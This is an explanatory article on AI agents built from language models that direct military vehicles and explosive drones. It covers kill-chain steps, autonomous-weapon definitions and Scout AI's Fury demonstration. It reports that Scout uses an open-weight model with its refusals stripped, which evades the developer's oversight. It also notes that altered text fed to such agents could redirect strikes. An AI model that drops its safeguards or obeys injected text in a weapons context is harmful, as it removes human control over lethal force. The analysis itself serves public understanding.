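# AI agents that direct explosive and lethal military tasks

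## What an AI agent is and what counts as an autonomous weapon

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal over several steps by planning, using tools and reacting to results. Defence companies are adapting commercial AI models to build agents for combat. A commander gives an order in ordinary language, and the software plans the mission, directs vehicles and drones, finds the target and destroys it. Navies have had weapons that pick out and attack targets by themselves since at least 1980, but putting a language model between the commander and the weapon is new. According to Transformer's 2026 article *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, the Pentagon launched a $100m prize challenge that year for "voice-controlled, autonomous drone swarming technology", and SpaceX and the AI company Anthropic reportedly made pitches.

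### From language model to agent

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Developers train it on large amounts of writing and computer code, adjusting its many internal numbers, called parameters, until its predictions are good. They then train it further on examples of useful answers so that it follows instructions. The model can interpret a request, lay out a plan or write code because each of these tasks amounts to continuing a text sensibly. On its own, though, an LLM only outputs text, so it cannot move a drone by writing "send the drone north".

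Engineers build an agent by wrapping the model in an ordinary program that runs a loop. The program gives the model a goal and a list of tools, which are pieces of software the model can call, such as a map search, a route planner, a drone's camera or a flight command. The model outputs a plan and a request for one of the tools. The program runs that tool and adds the result to the model's input, and the model outputs the next step based on that result. The loop repeats until the model outputs a message that the goal is met, the program reaches a limit on time or steps, or a person stops it.

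An agent ordered to photograph a bridge might plan to find the bridge on the map, choose a drone with enough battery, send it and check the picture. If the picture shows only fog, that result goes back into the model's input, and the next output may be a lower approach or a second drone. The agent can adjust this way even though no programmer wrote a rule about fog. That ability makes agents attractive, but it also means nobody can list in advance everything an agent will do.

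In a military system, the orchestrator is the agent that turns a commander's order into tasks and assigns them to vehicles and drones. Its tools can include other agents. The loop runs the same way whether a tool returns a weather forecast or releases a weapon, so the designers have to build in any wait for a person's approval before a strike.

### The kill chain

"Kill chain" is soldiers' term for the steps from finding a target to checking the effect of the strike. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, describes NATO's version in detail in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). For targets that turn up at short notice, it has seven steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit and assess.

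Suppose an ammunition truck is parked beside a farm building. A surveillance drone films the area, and a person or program detects a vehicle (find). An analyst identifies the vehicle and its exact location (fix). The drone keeps its camera on the truck in case it drives off (track). The next step involves most of the judgment (target). The commander's staff check that the truck is a lawful target, look for people in and around the farm, choose a weapon and obtain approval. The weapon flies to the truck and detonates (engage). The force collects any intelligence the strike makes available (exploit), then checks from the air whether the truck is destroyed or needs a second strike (assess).

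If planners had known about the truck a week earlier, it would have gone through a slower process with more paperwork. In that process, analysts put the truck on a list of candidate targets and check how accurate and recent the intelligence is. Reviewers then consider whether it is a lawful target and whether an attack would fit the rules of engagement, and place it on a target list, a restricted list or a no-strike list. After approval, the attacking crew must still make a positive identification, which means confirming that the vehicle they have found is the truck on the list.

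Selecting a target is therefore a long process of narrowing down possible targets through political, military and legal filters. Different people or programs can do different parts of it, so there is seldom a yes-or-no answer to whether an AI chose the target. As of August 2026, Sari found automated tools in use at every stage, but no existing system that automated the whole selection.

### Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons

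The US Department of Defense (DoD) classifies weapons by what a person still has to do after activating them. As quoted by Sari, DoD's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets ...". A semi-autonomous weapon system "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Here, engaging a target means using force against it.

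In the truck example, if an officer picks out the truck on a screen and a drone then flies there and strikes without further help, the weapon is semi-autonomous, however advanced its steering. Bumblebee, an AI-powered drone used in Ukraine, works similarly. Transformer reports that a human selects the target, after which the drone can complete the attack alone. If the officer instead draws a box on the map and orders the drone to attack any military truck inside it, the weapon is autonomous because the drone selects the particular truck. The aircraft and warhead may be identical in both cases.

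Even the box involves a human choice, because the officer chose the category "military truck" and the area. Sari points out that there is no authoritative account of what "selecting" a target includes, and he argues that neither identification nor selection is ever fully automated. He prefers definitions based on how the operator and the system divide the work. That seems right for agents in particular, since an agent can take over some steps of the kill chain but not others.

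Two details of the American definition of an autonomous weapon matter for AI agents. First, the definition, which *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* gives in full, expressly includes "operator-supervised" systems, so a weapon that can select and engage targets without further input is still autonomous even if a person can override it. Second, an operator must be a person. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) notes that the new edition no longer speaks of a "human operator", but that its glossary makes clear that an operator is human. If an orchestrator picks a truck and passes it to a drone, its choice therefore cannot make the drone's attack semi-autonomous, because the orchestrator is not a person.

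Neither label makes a weapon illegal. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, states in its *Defense Primer* (2026) that US policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons. The directive does require designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons.

States have no binding international definition of an autonomous weapon, though they have come closer to one. They have negotiated under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In the transcript of the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the Dutch chair of the treaty's expert group reports that the group adopted a text by consensus on 4 September 2026, including a characterization of lethal autonomous weapons. The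 June draft, as Sari quotes it, covered weapons and connected components that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described the adopted text as "defining" these weapons, but the chair called the paragraph "a working characterization" in the session before adoption, according to an automatic UN transcript. In November, the treaty's review conference gave the experts two more years and left open whether any instrument will be binding, the Turkish news outlet Anews reported.

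Negotiators argued over the verbs in that sentence. In September 2025 the chair's text covered systems that can "select and engage" a target, and Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* lists the word "identify" among the most debated issues of that week. By December the GGE on LAWS's draft *Rolling text* (2025) included all three verbs. Because "and" joins them, adding "identify" narrows the category, at least on paper. A weapon could fall outside it if a person still identifies the target.

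The Geneva text also uses a different test from the American one. DoD's definitions mix capability ("can select") with intention ("is intended to only engage"). The chair stated for the record that the Geneva wording depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. He also addressed the box on the map. He said that a particular formation the attackers have themselves identified counts as a "specific group of targets", but a class of objects within which the system determines what to attack does not. A weapon that chooses its targets from such a class therefore still falls within the characterization.

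### In, on and off the loop

Much of the public debate uses looser terms. With a human *in the loop*, the weapon attacks only after a person has chosen the target or approved the strike. With a human *on the loop*, the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human *off the loop* (many writers say "out of the loop"), nobody can intervene between activation and attack. These terms match fairly well the American categories of semi-autonomous, operator-supervised autonomous and unsupervised autonomous weapons.

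Phrases like "human in the loop" are not terms of US policy. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a 2022 analysis from the think tank CSIS, pointed out that "human in the loop" never appeared in DoD policy and that the policy did not require one. Such phrases also don't specify what the person knows or how much time they have. An officer who approves forty strikes an hour from a list and one who has studied a single truck all morning are both in the loop.

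### Autonomy before language models

Weapons that find and attack targets without operator input predate LLMs. The US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends ships against incoming missiles, entered service in 1980. During an engagement it searches, detects, evaluates the threat, tracks, fires and checks the result without operator input. According to Sari, more than twenty other states have adopted it. He lists Israel's Harpy among similar systems. Harpy is a loitering munition, an explosive drone that searches or waits over an area before it strikes. Its crew chooses the area and the kind of enemy radar to attack. The munition then finds an individual radar of that kind, homes in on its emissions and dives into the transmitter.

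The line between "automated" and "autonomous" weapons is hard to draw, though some people call machines like Phalanx and Harpy automated and reserve "autonomous" for more sophisticated ones. Transformer quotes a 2019 report by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) that found "no clear technical distinction" between the two. Phalanx and Harpy match a sensor reading against a profile that people set beforehand, as do much newer weapons. The older systems had easier targets, because an incoming missile or an active air-defence radar gives off a distinctive signal. Sari notes that armed forces have mostly used automated weapons against objects that are military by nature, in places with few civilians. A parked military truck gives off no such signal and may look much like a civilian one.

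### Three uses of AI in a strike

AI can enter the kill chain in three quite different places, and news reports often run them together.

Lawyers and officials call software that advises people a decision-support system. Project Maven, a US programme, detects and classifies objects in video and satellite images. Israel's Habsora reportedly cross-references phone, image and location data, for instance to confirm that a flagged phone number is at a certain address. Such software might mark the truck on a screen and put it at the top of a list, and a person would then decide what to do. Sari does not consider these systems weapons, because at least one human decision separates their output from any use of force. Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapon systems. Sari also warns that in some cases the operator may do little more than confirm the software's output.

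An AI agent can act as an orchestrator, which directs a group of machines. It might send one drone to search a farm road, another to watch a truck, and a third to strike. An orchestrator needs a model that can interpret an order and revise a plan. Today that is usually an LLM, often running in a distant data centre.

AI can also select targets from on board the weapon, usually with a small vision model trained to recognise objects in camera images. The model takes in a picture and outputs something like "truck, upper left", but it cannot interpret a commander's order. Because it runs on the drone itself, it keeps working when the enemy jams the radio. CRS gives operations with poor or no communications as a main reason for wanting autonomous weapons. Transformer reports that drones of the kind used in Ukraine often combine a small model on board for split-second recognition with larger ones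 in the cloud for the rest.

Existing definitions fit AI agents worst when the agents direct other machines. An orchestrator, the agent that directs them, looks like office software on its own, and the drone it directs looks semi-autonomous because it strikes only the targets it receives. Yet when the two work together, the target may not have been chosen by a person. Sari's reading of "weapon system" could resolve this problem, because it includes both the weapon and the computing equipment and communications links that directly enable it to work. On that reading, an orchestrator that picks targets for armed drones would probably be part of the weapon system, and the system as a whole would be autonomous. No court or treaty body has settled whether that reading is correct.

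### Three legal duties

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, binds the people who plan and decide on an attack, whatever software they use. Three of its duties come up constantly:

- Distinction: they may attack only combatants and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects.
- Proportionality: they may not attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive compared with the military advantage they anticipate.
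- Precaution: they must do everything feasible to verify the target and to spare civilians.

The question of whether harm to the farmer's family would be excessive arises only after somebody has established that the truck is military. When the order covers any military truck in a box on the map, nobody can examine the individual truck before launch, and lawyers disagree about how long the duty to verify the target lasts. The ICRC, as Sari reads it, suggests that the operator must complete the verification before activating the weapon. Sari argues that the duty continues until someone or something has identified the actual truck.

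## How commercial AI models are adapted for military vehicles and drones

A defence start-up can skip the most expensive part of building an AI model by starting with a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that others adapt to particular tasks. The company trains this model further on military data, connects it to the commands each machine accepts, and makes a version small enough to run on a vehicle.

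The main public example is Scout AI, a Californian start-up that Colby Adcock and Collin Otis founded in 2024. It calls its adapted model Fury, which is also the name of an unrelated combat aircraft, Anduril's FQ-44A, mentioned in DefenseScoop's *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032* (2026). Much of what the public knows about Scout's Fury comes from the company's announcements. The fullest outside account is TechCrunch's *Coby Adcock’s Scout AI raises $100 million to train its models*, which followed a tour of Scout's training range in April 2026 at the company's invitation.

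### Choosing a model to build on

Otis, Scout's chief technology officer, compares adapting a commercial model to training a soldier. An 18-year-old recruit arrives with general intelligence, and the army teaches the job. A commercial model can already interpret a sentence, recognise a truck in a photograph and lay out a plan, so Scout only has to teach it the rest. Otis told TechCrunch that Scout has agreements with "very well known hyperscalers", the companies that run the largest data centres, to supply its starting models, but he would not say which models. Scout plans to build its own models from scratch in the coming years, and its founders say much of their new funding will go towards this.

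The best model on the market may not be available for this work. A developer that runs a model in its own data centres can turn away military customers or limit what they do, and Otis complained that none of the AI companies is open to "running agents on one-way attack drones". Agents built from the best-known LLMs also reject military commanders' orders about 98% of the time, according to Defense One (2026), which cited a paper that one of its interviewees co-wrote. That figure must depend heavily on which orders the researchers tried, but even a much lower rate would make an unmodified chatbot useless for commanding drones.

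### Open-weight models and oversight

Companies can get around both obstacles by using an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the trained parameters so that anyone can run or retrain it without the developer's involvement. Scout told the technology magazine WIRED that it uses an open-weight model with its restrictions removed. Otis declined to tell TechCrunch whether Scout uses open-weight models, such as those from Chinese companies. Jacobs drew on the WIRED interview in *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests*, but wrote only that such models "may be stripped of built-in constraints". Scout's agreements with hyperscalers don't rule out an open-weight model, since some of those companies publish open weights.

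When a customer uses a model through the developer's own service, the developer can monitor that use, suspend the account or withdraw a faulty version. It can't do any of this once the model's parameters are on someone else's computers. It may never learn that its model is in a weapon, which makes licence terms hard to enforce. The developer's published safety tests were also run on the original model, and further training can change how a model behaves. Scout and its military customers therefore have to check the altered model themselves, and outsiders can't check it without knowing which model it is based on.

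Removing the restrictions is not reckless in itself, because a civilian chatbot's refusals are crude, and a model that refused every violent order would also refuse lawful ones. But if the model no longer refuses, something else has to stop unlawful orders. Jacobs reports that Scout says its software operates under defined rules of engagement and that its safeguards follow US military protocols and the Geneva Conventions. Scout's 2026 announcements include no test results to support these claims.

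Armed forces also have a good reason to want to hold the model's parameters themselves. The model then keeps working when the link to the supplier fails, and the supplier cannot change it or switch it off during an operation. This independence is a large advantage for a commander in a jammed area, but it also ends the developer's oversight.

### From hand-coded rules to vision-language-action models

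Engineers have traditionally built self-driving vehicles as a chain of separate programs. One program detects objects, another predicts how they will move, and a third plans a path using rules that people wrote. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that this design works well in structured places but breaks down in unusual ones. Errors also pass from one program to the next. If the detector labels tall grass as a wall, the planner will needlessly steer around it.

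A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and instructions into movement commands for a machine. Hu and colleagues summarise it as a = H(F(x)). The input x can include images from several cameras, laser-scanner readings, the vehicle's speed and steering angle, and an instruction such as "turn left at the next intersection". F, a vision-language model (an LLM that can also process images), combines these inputs into one set of numbers. H, the "action head", turns those numbers into the action a. Depending on the design, the action is a series of points to drive through, a speed and a curve to follow, or direct settings for steering, throttle and brake. Some models write the action as text, which another program converts into commands.

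Google DeepMind released the first VLAs in 2023, according to TechCrunch. Their appeal is that general knowledge carries over to controlling a vehicle. Otis compares this to a person handed a drone controller, who learns to fly within minutes because they only have to connect what they already know to a pair of joysticks. A VLA that has learned what mud and fallen trees look like from vast numbers of pictures and texts may need fairly little training on driving to avoid them. This matters most off-road, where there are no lane markings to follow. *Visual Prompt Based Reasoning for Offroad Mapping using Multimodal LLMs* (2026) calls reliable off-road navigation an open problem and gives farming, planetary exploration and search and rescue as reasons to solve it.

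Hand-coded systems are more predictable than agents. Researchers quoted by Defense One wrote that "a waypoint-following drone cannot misinterpret an instruction", whereas an agent can. Hu and colleagues consider VLAs easier to interpret than earlier networks that turned camera images directly into steering, because a VLA can also output a verbal explanation. However, that explanation may not reflect what determined the steering.

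Many designers therefore combine the two approaches. A slow vision-language model decides what to do, and a conventional planner works out the path and enforces physical and safety limits. Scout appears to do something similar. In its February announcement, Scout AI (2026) contrasted Fury with systems that rely on "hand-engineered code and conditional logic". But TechCrunch found that Scout's full system also includes deterministic software, which always gives the same output for the same input.

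### Training on the trails

Scout trains its model further at a US military base in central California, on a range it calls Foundry. Drivers take four-seat all-terrain vehicles around hillside trails in eight-hour shifts. Afterwards they log where they had to take over from the software, and Scout uses these logs to improve the model through reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good actions. When TechCrunch visited, the company had been training on these vehicles for six weeks, after starting with civilian ones.

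The reporter rode in the vehicle as it drove itself around a 6.5-kilometre loop, on trails with steep hills, loose sand and tracks that disappeared. The vehicle kept to the right on wide trails and to the middle on narrow ones, as its human trainers did. It slowed suddenly a few times, which the staff attributed to confusion about where to go next. It is not ready to drive entirely off the trails.

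Scout is betting that a VLA can become a fully capable driver with a fairly small set of real drives plus simulations. One good ride on the company's own training range is weak evidence for that, since the vehicle had practised there. The starting models also seem to differ widely in how well they handle off-road driving. *FastRoverVLA* (Zhao, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested several existing driving models on recordings of off-road drives without retraining them. When predicting the vehicle's position three seconds ahead, a system for off-road driving was off by 0.8 metres on average, compared with 14 metres for SimLingo, which was built for roads. Skill at road driving clearly doesn't guarantee skill off-road, though the comparison is rough because the researchers had to adapt the models' inputs and how far ahead they predicted.

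Scout says it trains its models on military data as well as on driving, so that a vehicle carrying supplies would be prepared to meet an enemy tank. Lieutenant Colonel Nick Rinaldi, who supervises Scout's work for the Army Applications Laboratory, told TechCrunch that VLAs are worth investigating for targeting because they might reason about threats. But he said automated targeting is hard and unlikely to be used outside constrained environments in the near term.

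### Connecting the model to each machine

A drone's flight software accepts only certain commands in a set format, and a truck from another manufacturer accepts different ones, so an engineer normally writes a translation program for each machine. Scout AI says its orchestrator instead reads each machine's documentation and writes commands in the right format. The machine's own flight or driving software doesn't change.

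If this works reliably, an army could add a new drone to a mixed fleet without months of programming. Scout claims that the software works with poor communications and extends to every domain of warfare. Its February video showed a demonstration with one ground vehicle and several drones, which ended with an explosive drone destroying a truck. The company chose the site and the task. The flight software will reject a command it cannot parse, but may well accept a correctly formatted command to fly to the wrong field.

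### Fitting a model onto a vehicle

The largest models need more computing power than a small vehicle can carry. Jacobs reports that Scout plans the mission with a model of more than 100 billion parameters and runs models of around 10 billion on the ground vehicle and drones. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, the parameters alone take up more than 200 gigabytes for the large model and about 20 for a small one. A single high-end graphics card can hold the small model but not the large one.

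Developers can make a small model by training it to imitate a larger model's answers, storing each parameter with less precision, or removing parameters that contribute little. Each method usually reduces accuracy, and the added errors may occur mostly in rare situations that have little effect on an average test score. Scout's announcements don't explain how it makes its small models. For its attack drones, it is working on a different arrangement, in which a larger "quarterback" platform flies with the group and carries extra computing power to command the other drones.

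Another way to save computing is to run the model less often. Zhao and colleagues, from several Chinese universities, tried this with Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The model takes an image and outputs a list of planned speeds and curves for the next few moments. At each update, a simple program adjusts this plan to the vehicle's measured motion, carries out the first step and saves the rest for the next update. If the plan contains sharp changes of speed or direction, the program calls the model again sooner.

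On two collections of recorded drives, the program called the model at 6.0% and 4.8% of updates, which reduced the computing needed to run the model by factors of about 17 and 21. The predicted position three seconds ahead was also 18% and 37% more accurate than when the model ran at every update, mainly because the program kept its corrections. However, these were recordings, so a poor plan could not send the vehicle off course. The program also reads no new images between calls, so if a person stepped onto the track, this part of the system would not detect them until the next call.

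The researchers present their work as off-road driving research, and they tested it without a vehicle. But an army moving ammunition across open country faces much the same problem, and the team has published its code. Much of the technical work on adapting these models is civilian in this way, so it is available to armies in China, the United States or anywhere else.

### Supplies first, weapons later

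Scout intends to begin with logistics. Its executives expect its driving software to be used first for automated resupply, such as carrying water or ammunition to distant posts, or for a convoy in which six to ten autonomous vehicles follow a crewed truck. Adcock expects Ox to be the first product Scout sells widely. It combines command software with rugged computers and could let one soldier direct several drones and vehicles. A typical instruction would be to go to a certain point and watch for enemy forces.

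Scout plans to add weapons later. It described a mission to TechCrunch in which a group of explosive drones would search an area for hidden tanks and attack them, possibly without human intervention. Jay Adams, the retired Army captain who leads Scout's operations team, said the company can program the drones to attack only within a set area, or only after a person confirms the target. If the area is the only limit, the drone still selects the target, which makes it an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition. Otis argues that the alternative in such a mission might be artillery fire, which is less precise. He may be right that the drones' explosives would land more accurately, but a drone could still misidentify a vehicle and hit the wrong one.

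Funding so far is based more on expected use than actual use. Scout has won development contracts totalling $11 million from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, the Army Applications Laboratory and other defence customers. Scout AI (2026) says it booked that sum in its first year and had 34 staff by April 2026. John (2025) reports in *Army awards three OTA agreements for UxS Autonomy* that one Army programme gave Scout and two competitors, Forterra and Overland AI, about $15.5 million between them to put their driving software on infantry vehicles. In its release on the award, Scout AI (2025) mentioned possible Army purchases of up to $150 million, but that figure is a ceiling on later orders, and the Army had not committed to spending it.

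Private investors have put in far more. Defense One's *Robot maker emerges from stealth with $15M in seed capital* (2025) reports that Scout raised $15 million in its first round. Scout then raised $100 million in April 2026, in a round led by Align Ventures and Draper Associates. Investors were once much warier of military work. Fortune (2025) reports that Shield AI, whose founders set out in 2015 to bring civilian autonomy to the battlefield, turned down an early $5 million offer because it required the company to drop its military focus.

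### Comparable work

Scout's competitors have also started with transport. Overland AI (2026) says that during a month-long Army exercise in Louisiana, four of its vehicles cut resupply times by about half, scouted a route and carried equipment to detect drones. Soldiers sent one vehicle out as a decoy while another delivered supplies to a sniper team. These are the company's figures, and its announcement does not mention a language model, so the vehicles may well use a more conventional kind of autonomy than Scout's. Overland has gone further commercially, with a Marine Corps production contract reported in *USMC awards $20 million contract for first autonomous ground vehicles* (Seck, 2026). The U.S. Army has also picked six suppliers for autonomous infantry resupply, including Overland, Forterra and the American arm of the German arms maker Rheinmetall.

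The same vehicles can carry weapons. In October 2026 DARPA sent four autonomous vehicles to search for simulated enemies at Fort Knox, Kentucky, under a programme called RACER. Scout had joined the programme late, and Overland emerged from it. A technician there said soldiers could mount machine guns, drones or rockets on the vehicles, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*. The vehicles moved and detected targets autonomously, but a human operator had to approve any engagement, and the rocket they fired was simulated. The headline *Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets* (Campbell and Slayton, 2026) could suggest that the robots attacked by themselves.

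Other companies adapt AI for command work without connecting it to vehicles. Vincent (2026) reports in *Smack Technologies lands new deal for AI prototype to enhance joint military campaigning* that the company, for example, is developing a prototype for US Special Operations Command to help with joint military campaigns.

As of April 2026, no company had deployed a VLA in an operational setting, TechCrunch reported. The Army's 1st Cavalry Division is trying out autonomy technology from 20 companies, including Scout, in training, and expects to bring the successful products on its next deployment, in 2027. The Army is also setting up an autonomous systems command, whose priorities for fielding by fiscal 2028 include autonomous fires, combat vehicles and reconnaissance, according to Military Times' *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (2026).

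## How one plain-language order led to a detonation in the Scout AI demonstration

In February 2026 Scout AI showed its Fury software carrying out an attack from a single order. At a military base in central California, a self-driving off-road vehicle and two explosive drones searched for an unoccupied truck, and one of the drones blew it up. WIRED reported on the demonstration, and Scout published a video and a press release. The demonstration is probably the most detailed public example of agents built on language models running a mission from order to strike.

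### From the order to the explosion

WIRED printed the order, a few short sentences telling Fury to send one ground vehicle to a checkpoint called Alpha, carry out a strike with two drones, destroy the blue truck 500 metres east of the airfield, and send confirmation. Accounts differ on whether the commander typed or spoke it. TechSpot, which published Jacobs's article, describes someone entering a command phrase, while New Atlas' *Fury platform brings agentic AI to battlefield drones* describes "simple verbal orders". Scout mentions only its command interface.

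Fury works in three layers. The top layer is the orchestrator, a model with more than 100 billion parameters that interpreted the order. WIRED reported that it can run in a secure cloud or on an on-site computer with no outside connection. According to Scout AI, the orchestrator drew up a mission plan, submitted it to the commander for approval, and then gave each machine its task in natural language.

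Those tasks went to the middle layer, models of about 10 billion parameters running on the ground vehicle and the drones. Each model was also an agent. It used its task and its machine's sensor data to choose the next action, then sent commands to the bottom layer, the software that steers the vehicle or keeps the drone level.

The layers work at different speeds. A drone in gusty wind needs many small corrections every second, and a very large model is far too slow to make them. The plan for the whole mission may need to change only every minute or so. Separate layers also let a drone continue its task if it loses contact with the orchestrator. But the order goes through two language models before anything moves, and the first passes tasks to the second in ordinary language, so either one can misinterpret its instructions.

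The vehicle set off down a dirt road within seconds of the order. A few minutes later it stopped and released the two drones, which flew to the area where the truck was supposed to be. One drone spotted the truck, and WIRED reported that the agent on that drone then issued the command to fly at the truck and detonate the charge. Scout says the mission finished with a battle damage assessment, the last step of the kill chain, which would have supplied the confirmation the commander had asked for.

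Scout gives the orchestrator a larger role in the final stage than WIRED does. The company says that Fury combines video and position data from all the machines throughout the mission, and that when one drone identifies the truck, Fury redirects the others and "autonomously sequences follow-on actions". So it isn't clear whether the decision to attack came from the large model or the small one on the drone. Anyone trying to stop a strike would need to know which, because losing the radio link stops an attack that needs a final command from the orchestrator but not one that the drone's own model starts.

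### What the order fixes and what it leaves open

A soldier would find nothing odd in the order. Taken apart, though, it leaves a good deal for the software to fill in.

| Part of the order | What it fixes | What it leaves to the software |
|---|---|---|
| One ground vehicle to checkpoint Alpha | The number of vehicles and the destination | The route, the speed, and what to do if the track is blocked |
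| A strike with two drones | The number of drones | Whether both explode, or one attacks while the other watches |
| The blue truck | The type of vehicle and its colour | What counts as blue, and which truck to attack if there are several |
| 500 metres east of the airfield | The rough location | Where to measure from, and how far to search |
| Send confirmation | That a report must come back | What counts as destroyed, and whether to attack again |

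The location in the order is less exact than it looks, because the distance could be measured from different parts of the airfield. If the runway is 1,500 metres long and runs east to west, measuring from its middle instead of its eastern end moves the target area by 750 metres, which is more than the distance given in the order. This hardly matters on a map with one airfield and one truck nearby, but in a town it could place the target area on a different street.

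Suppose the drones find two blue trucks. The order mentions only one and gives no way to distinguish between them. The software could attack the truck nearer the stated point, attack both, since it has two drones, or report back and wait. Only reporting back and waiting leaves the choice with the commander. An LLM will usually produce an answer even when an instruction fits two things equally well, so the designers have to add a rule that makes it report back and wait.

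A different problem arises if the truck has driven off. According to New Atlas, if Fury were told to find a red vehicle that it could not see, it could send out other drones as scouts and adjust its plan. This is sensible in a search, but under an order to destroy, every extra street the drones search makes them more likely to come across a different blue truck. To prevent this, a commander would have to limit the search area, and this order includes no such limit.

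The order also does not mention people. If someone walked up to the truck after the commander had approved the plan, a human soldier would probably hold back or ask over the radio, because training and the rules of engagement apply whether or not an order repeats them. Software needs equivalent limits. Scout says the orchestrator enforces limits on timing, priorities, mission phases and "operational authorities", so Fury may well have had some that do not appear in the order. An ordinary program can easily check whether a drone has crossed a line on a map. Holding fire because of a bystander is much harder, because the system has to detect a person in video and then weigh the possible harm.

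Even if the truck matched the order's description perfectly, that would not make it a lawful target. Its color is poor evidence of military use, since blue trucks are more often civilian than military. Someone had to establish beforehand that this truck was worth attacking, and in the demonstration Scout had done so by choosing the task. In a war, the same order would depend on earlier intelligence work, and the software could not use the order to check whether that work was sound.

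### Who could have stopped the strike

If Scout's description is right, the commander had one formal decision to make after giving the order, which was whether to approve the plan. No drone had left the ground vehicle yet, so the commander was approving an attack on a truck that the system had not seen and that was identified only by its colour and rough location.

Someone could also have called the vehicle back during the few minutes it took to reach the checkpoint, or stopped the operation when the drones were released. The most useful point to stop was when a drone first had the truck on camera, because a person could then have compared the picture with what the commander had meant and looked for bystanders. After that, the drone was on its way and only seconds remained.

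Scout says it kept "a human operator in the loop for supervision". In the usual terminology, an operator who only supervises is *on* the loop. Its release describes no second approval after the drone found the truck. It also doesn't explain how the operator could have called off the attack, or whether the operator saw the drone's picture in time to do so. Scout says it can program its drones to wait for a person's confirmation, but there is no public information on whether it did so for the demonstration.

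Later retellings went further than the original reports. TechSpot wrote that the system carried out the "kill sequence without real-time human intervention" and that a drone received "computational clearance" to detonate. Neither claim comes from WIRED. The first may be a fair guess, but it wouldn't mean that a supervisor was unable to intervene. The second suggests that a separate program authorised the explosion, and neither Scout nor WIRED described one. New Atlas, which relied on company material, wrote of "autonomous combat" and left out the commander's approval of the plan. Readers of these two retellings would reasonably conclude that no person had any part in the attack after the order, which contradicts the company's description.

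This uncertainty also affects how to classify the weapon. Under the Pentagon's definition, Fury was semi-autonomous if the commander had a particular truck in mind, perhaps from earlier surveillance, and autonomous if any truck that fitted the description would do, even though the order would be worded the same way in both cases.

### Demonstrations and fielded weapons

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania who used to work on emerging military technology at the Pentagon, told WIRED that defence start-ups should be pushing AI forward in this way if the United States wants to lead in military AI. But he warned against confusing their demonstrations with capabilities in the field, which need reliability and cybersecurity good enough for military use.

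Scout says it ran the demonstration on real hardware without a script, computer graphics or manual control. If so, the demonstration wasn't faked, but Horowitz's point still applies. The published accounts don't mention any jamming, decoys, second truck or bystander, and a single success is very little evidence of how often the system would fail.

Cybersecurity may be the harder requirement for this design. Fury reads each machine's documentation to learn how to command it, and its agents receive their tasks as ordinary text. Text from outside can therefore influence what the weapons do, and an enemy who altered that text might not need to break into the flight software.

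### The Pentagon's prize for orchestrators

Five weeks before Scout showed Fury, the Pentagon offered up to $100 million for software of the same kind. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's office for bringing in commercial technology, launched the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator prize on 13 January 2026 with the US Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, part of US Special Operations Command. DIU (2026) asked for software that turns a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into instructions for machines from any manufacturer.

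The Pentagon's $100M prize is meant to solve a shortage of drone operators. Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* (2026) explains that Ukrainian units fly one drone at a time, and that American commanders cannot spare the troops to do the same. An earlier Pentagon programme, Replicator, tried to buy thousands of small drones quickly and missed its August delivery goal. Buying the drones would not have been enough. The Navy has held events with groups of robots for more than a decade, but in one series about a dozen boats carried out very simple manoeuvres, and in another the drones' manoeuvres were choreographed.

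Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who led the warfare group at the launch, wanted troops to give orders in "plain language that expresses desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities". Scout's order meets only the first of those criteria. It states the desired effect, the destruction of the truck, but no deadline, priority or constraint on harm to anyone nearby. Donovan also called the human "the ethical decision maker", who must always understand what the system is doing and why.

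Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026) quotes the guidance for companies. Some of its sample commands are simple, such as putting five craft into a diagonal formation. Another is to hold position, save battery and wait for further tasks "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". Software can easily check whether something has crossed a line, but deciding whether a van full of people is a threat is harder. The command also omits what the machines should do if it is.

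The guidance also requires the software to cope with an unreliable radio link, and says it may eventually have to run without access to the cloud. Operators must also see a realistic picture of which links are working, "preventing false assumptions of control". Without that picture, any form of human supervision can fail without the operator noticing. The map may show every drone under command when the enemy has been jamming one of them for two minutes, and if the operator presses stop, that drone will not receive the command.

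Giving orders by voice adds another source of error. Breaking Defense says this is probably the hardest part of the project, because speech software still lags behind text software and has to work amid battlefield noise. Voice control is attractive because troops under fire want to keep their hands on a weapon and their eyes on their surroundings. The company Primordial says it has already tested voice-operated drones with Army special operators.

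Companies had until 25 January to apply, and those selected had to be ready to begin testing within ten days of being told. The contest runs in rounds over about six months, and a company that fails a round is out. Manson reports in *SpaceX to compete in Pentagon contest for autonomous drone tech* that the contest has five phases, the first of which involves only software. Later phases add "target-related awareness and sharing" and finally "launch to termination", which appears to mean the whole mission from the drones' launch to its end. The contest therefore starts with formations and may end with something close to Scout's demonstration.

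### Who entered and how far the contest has got

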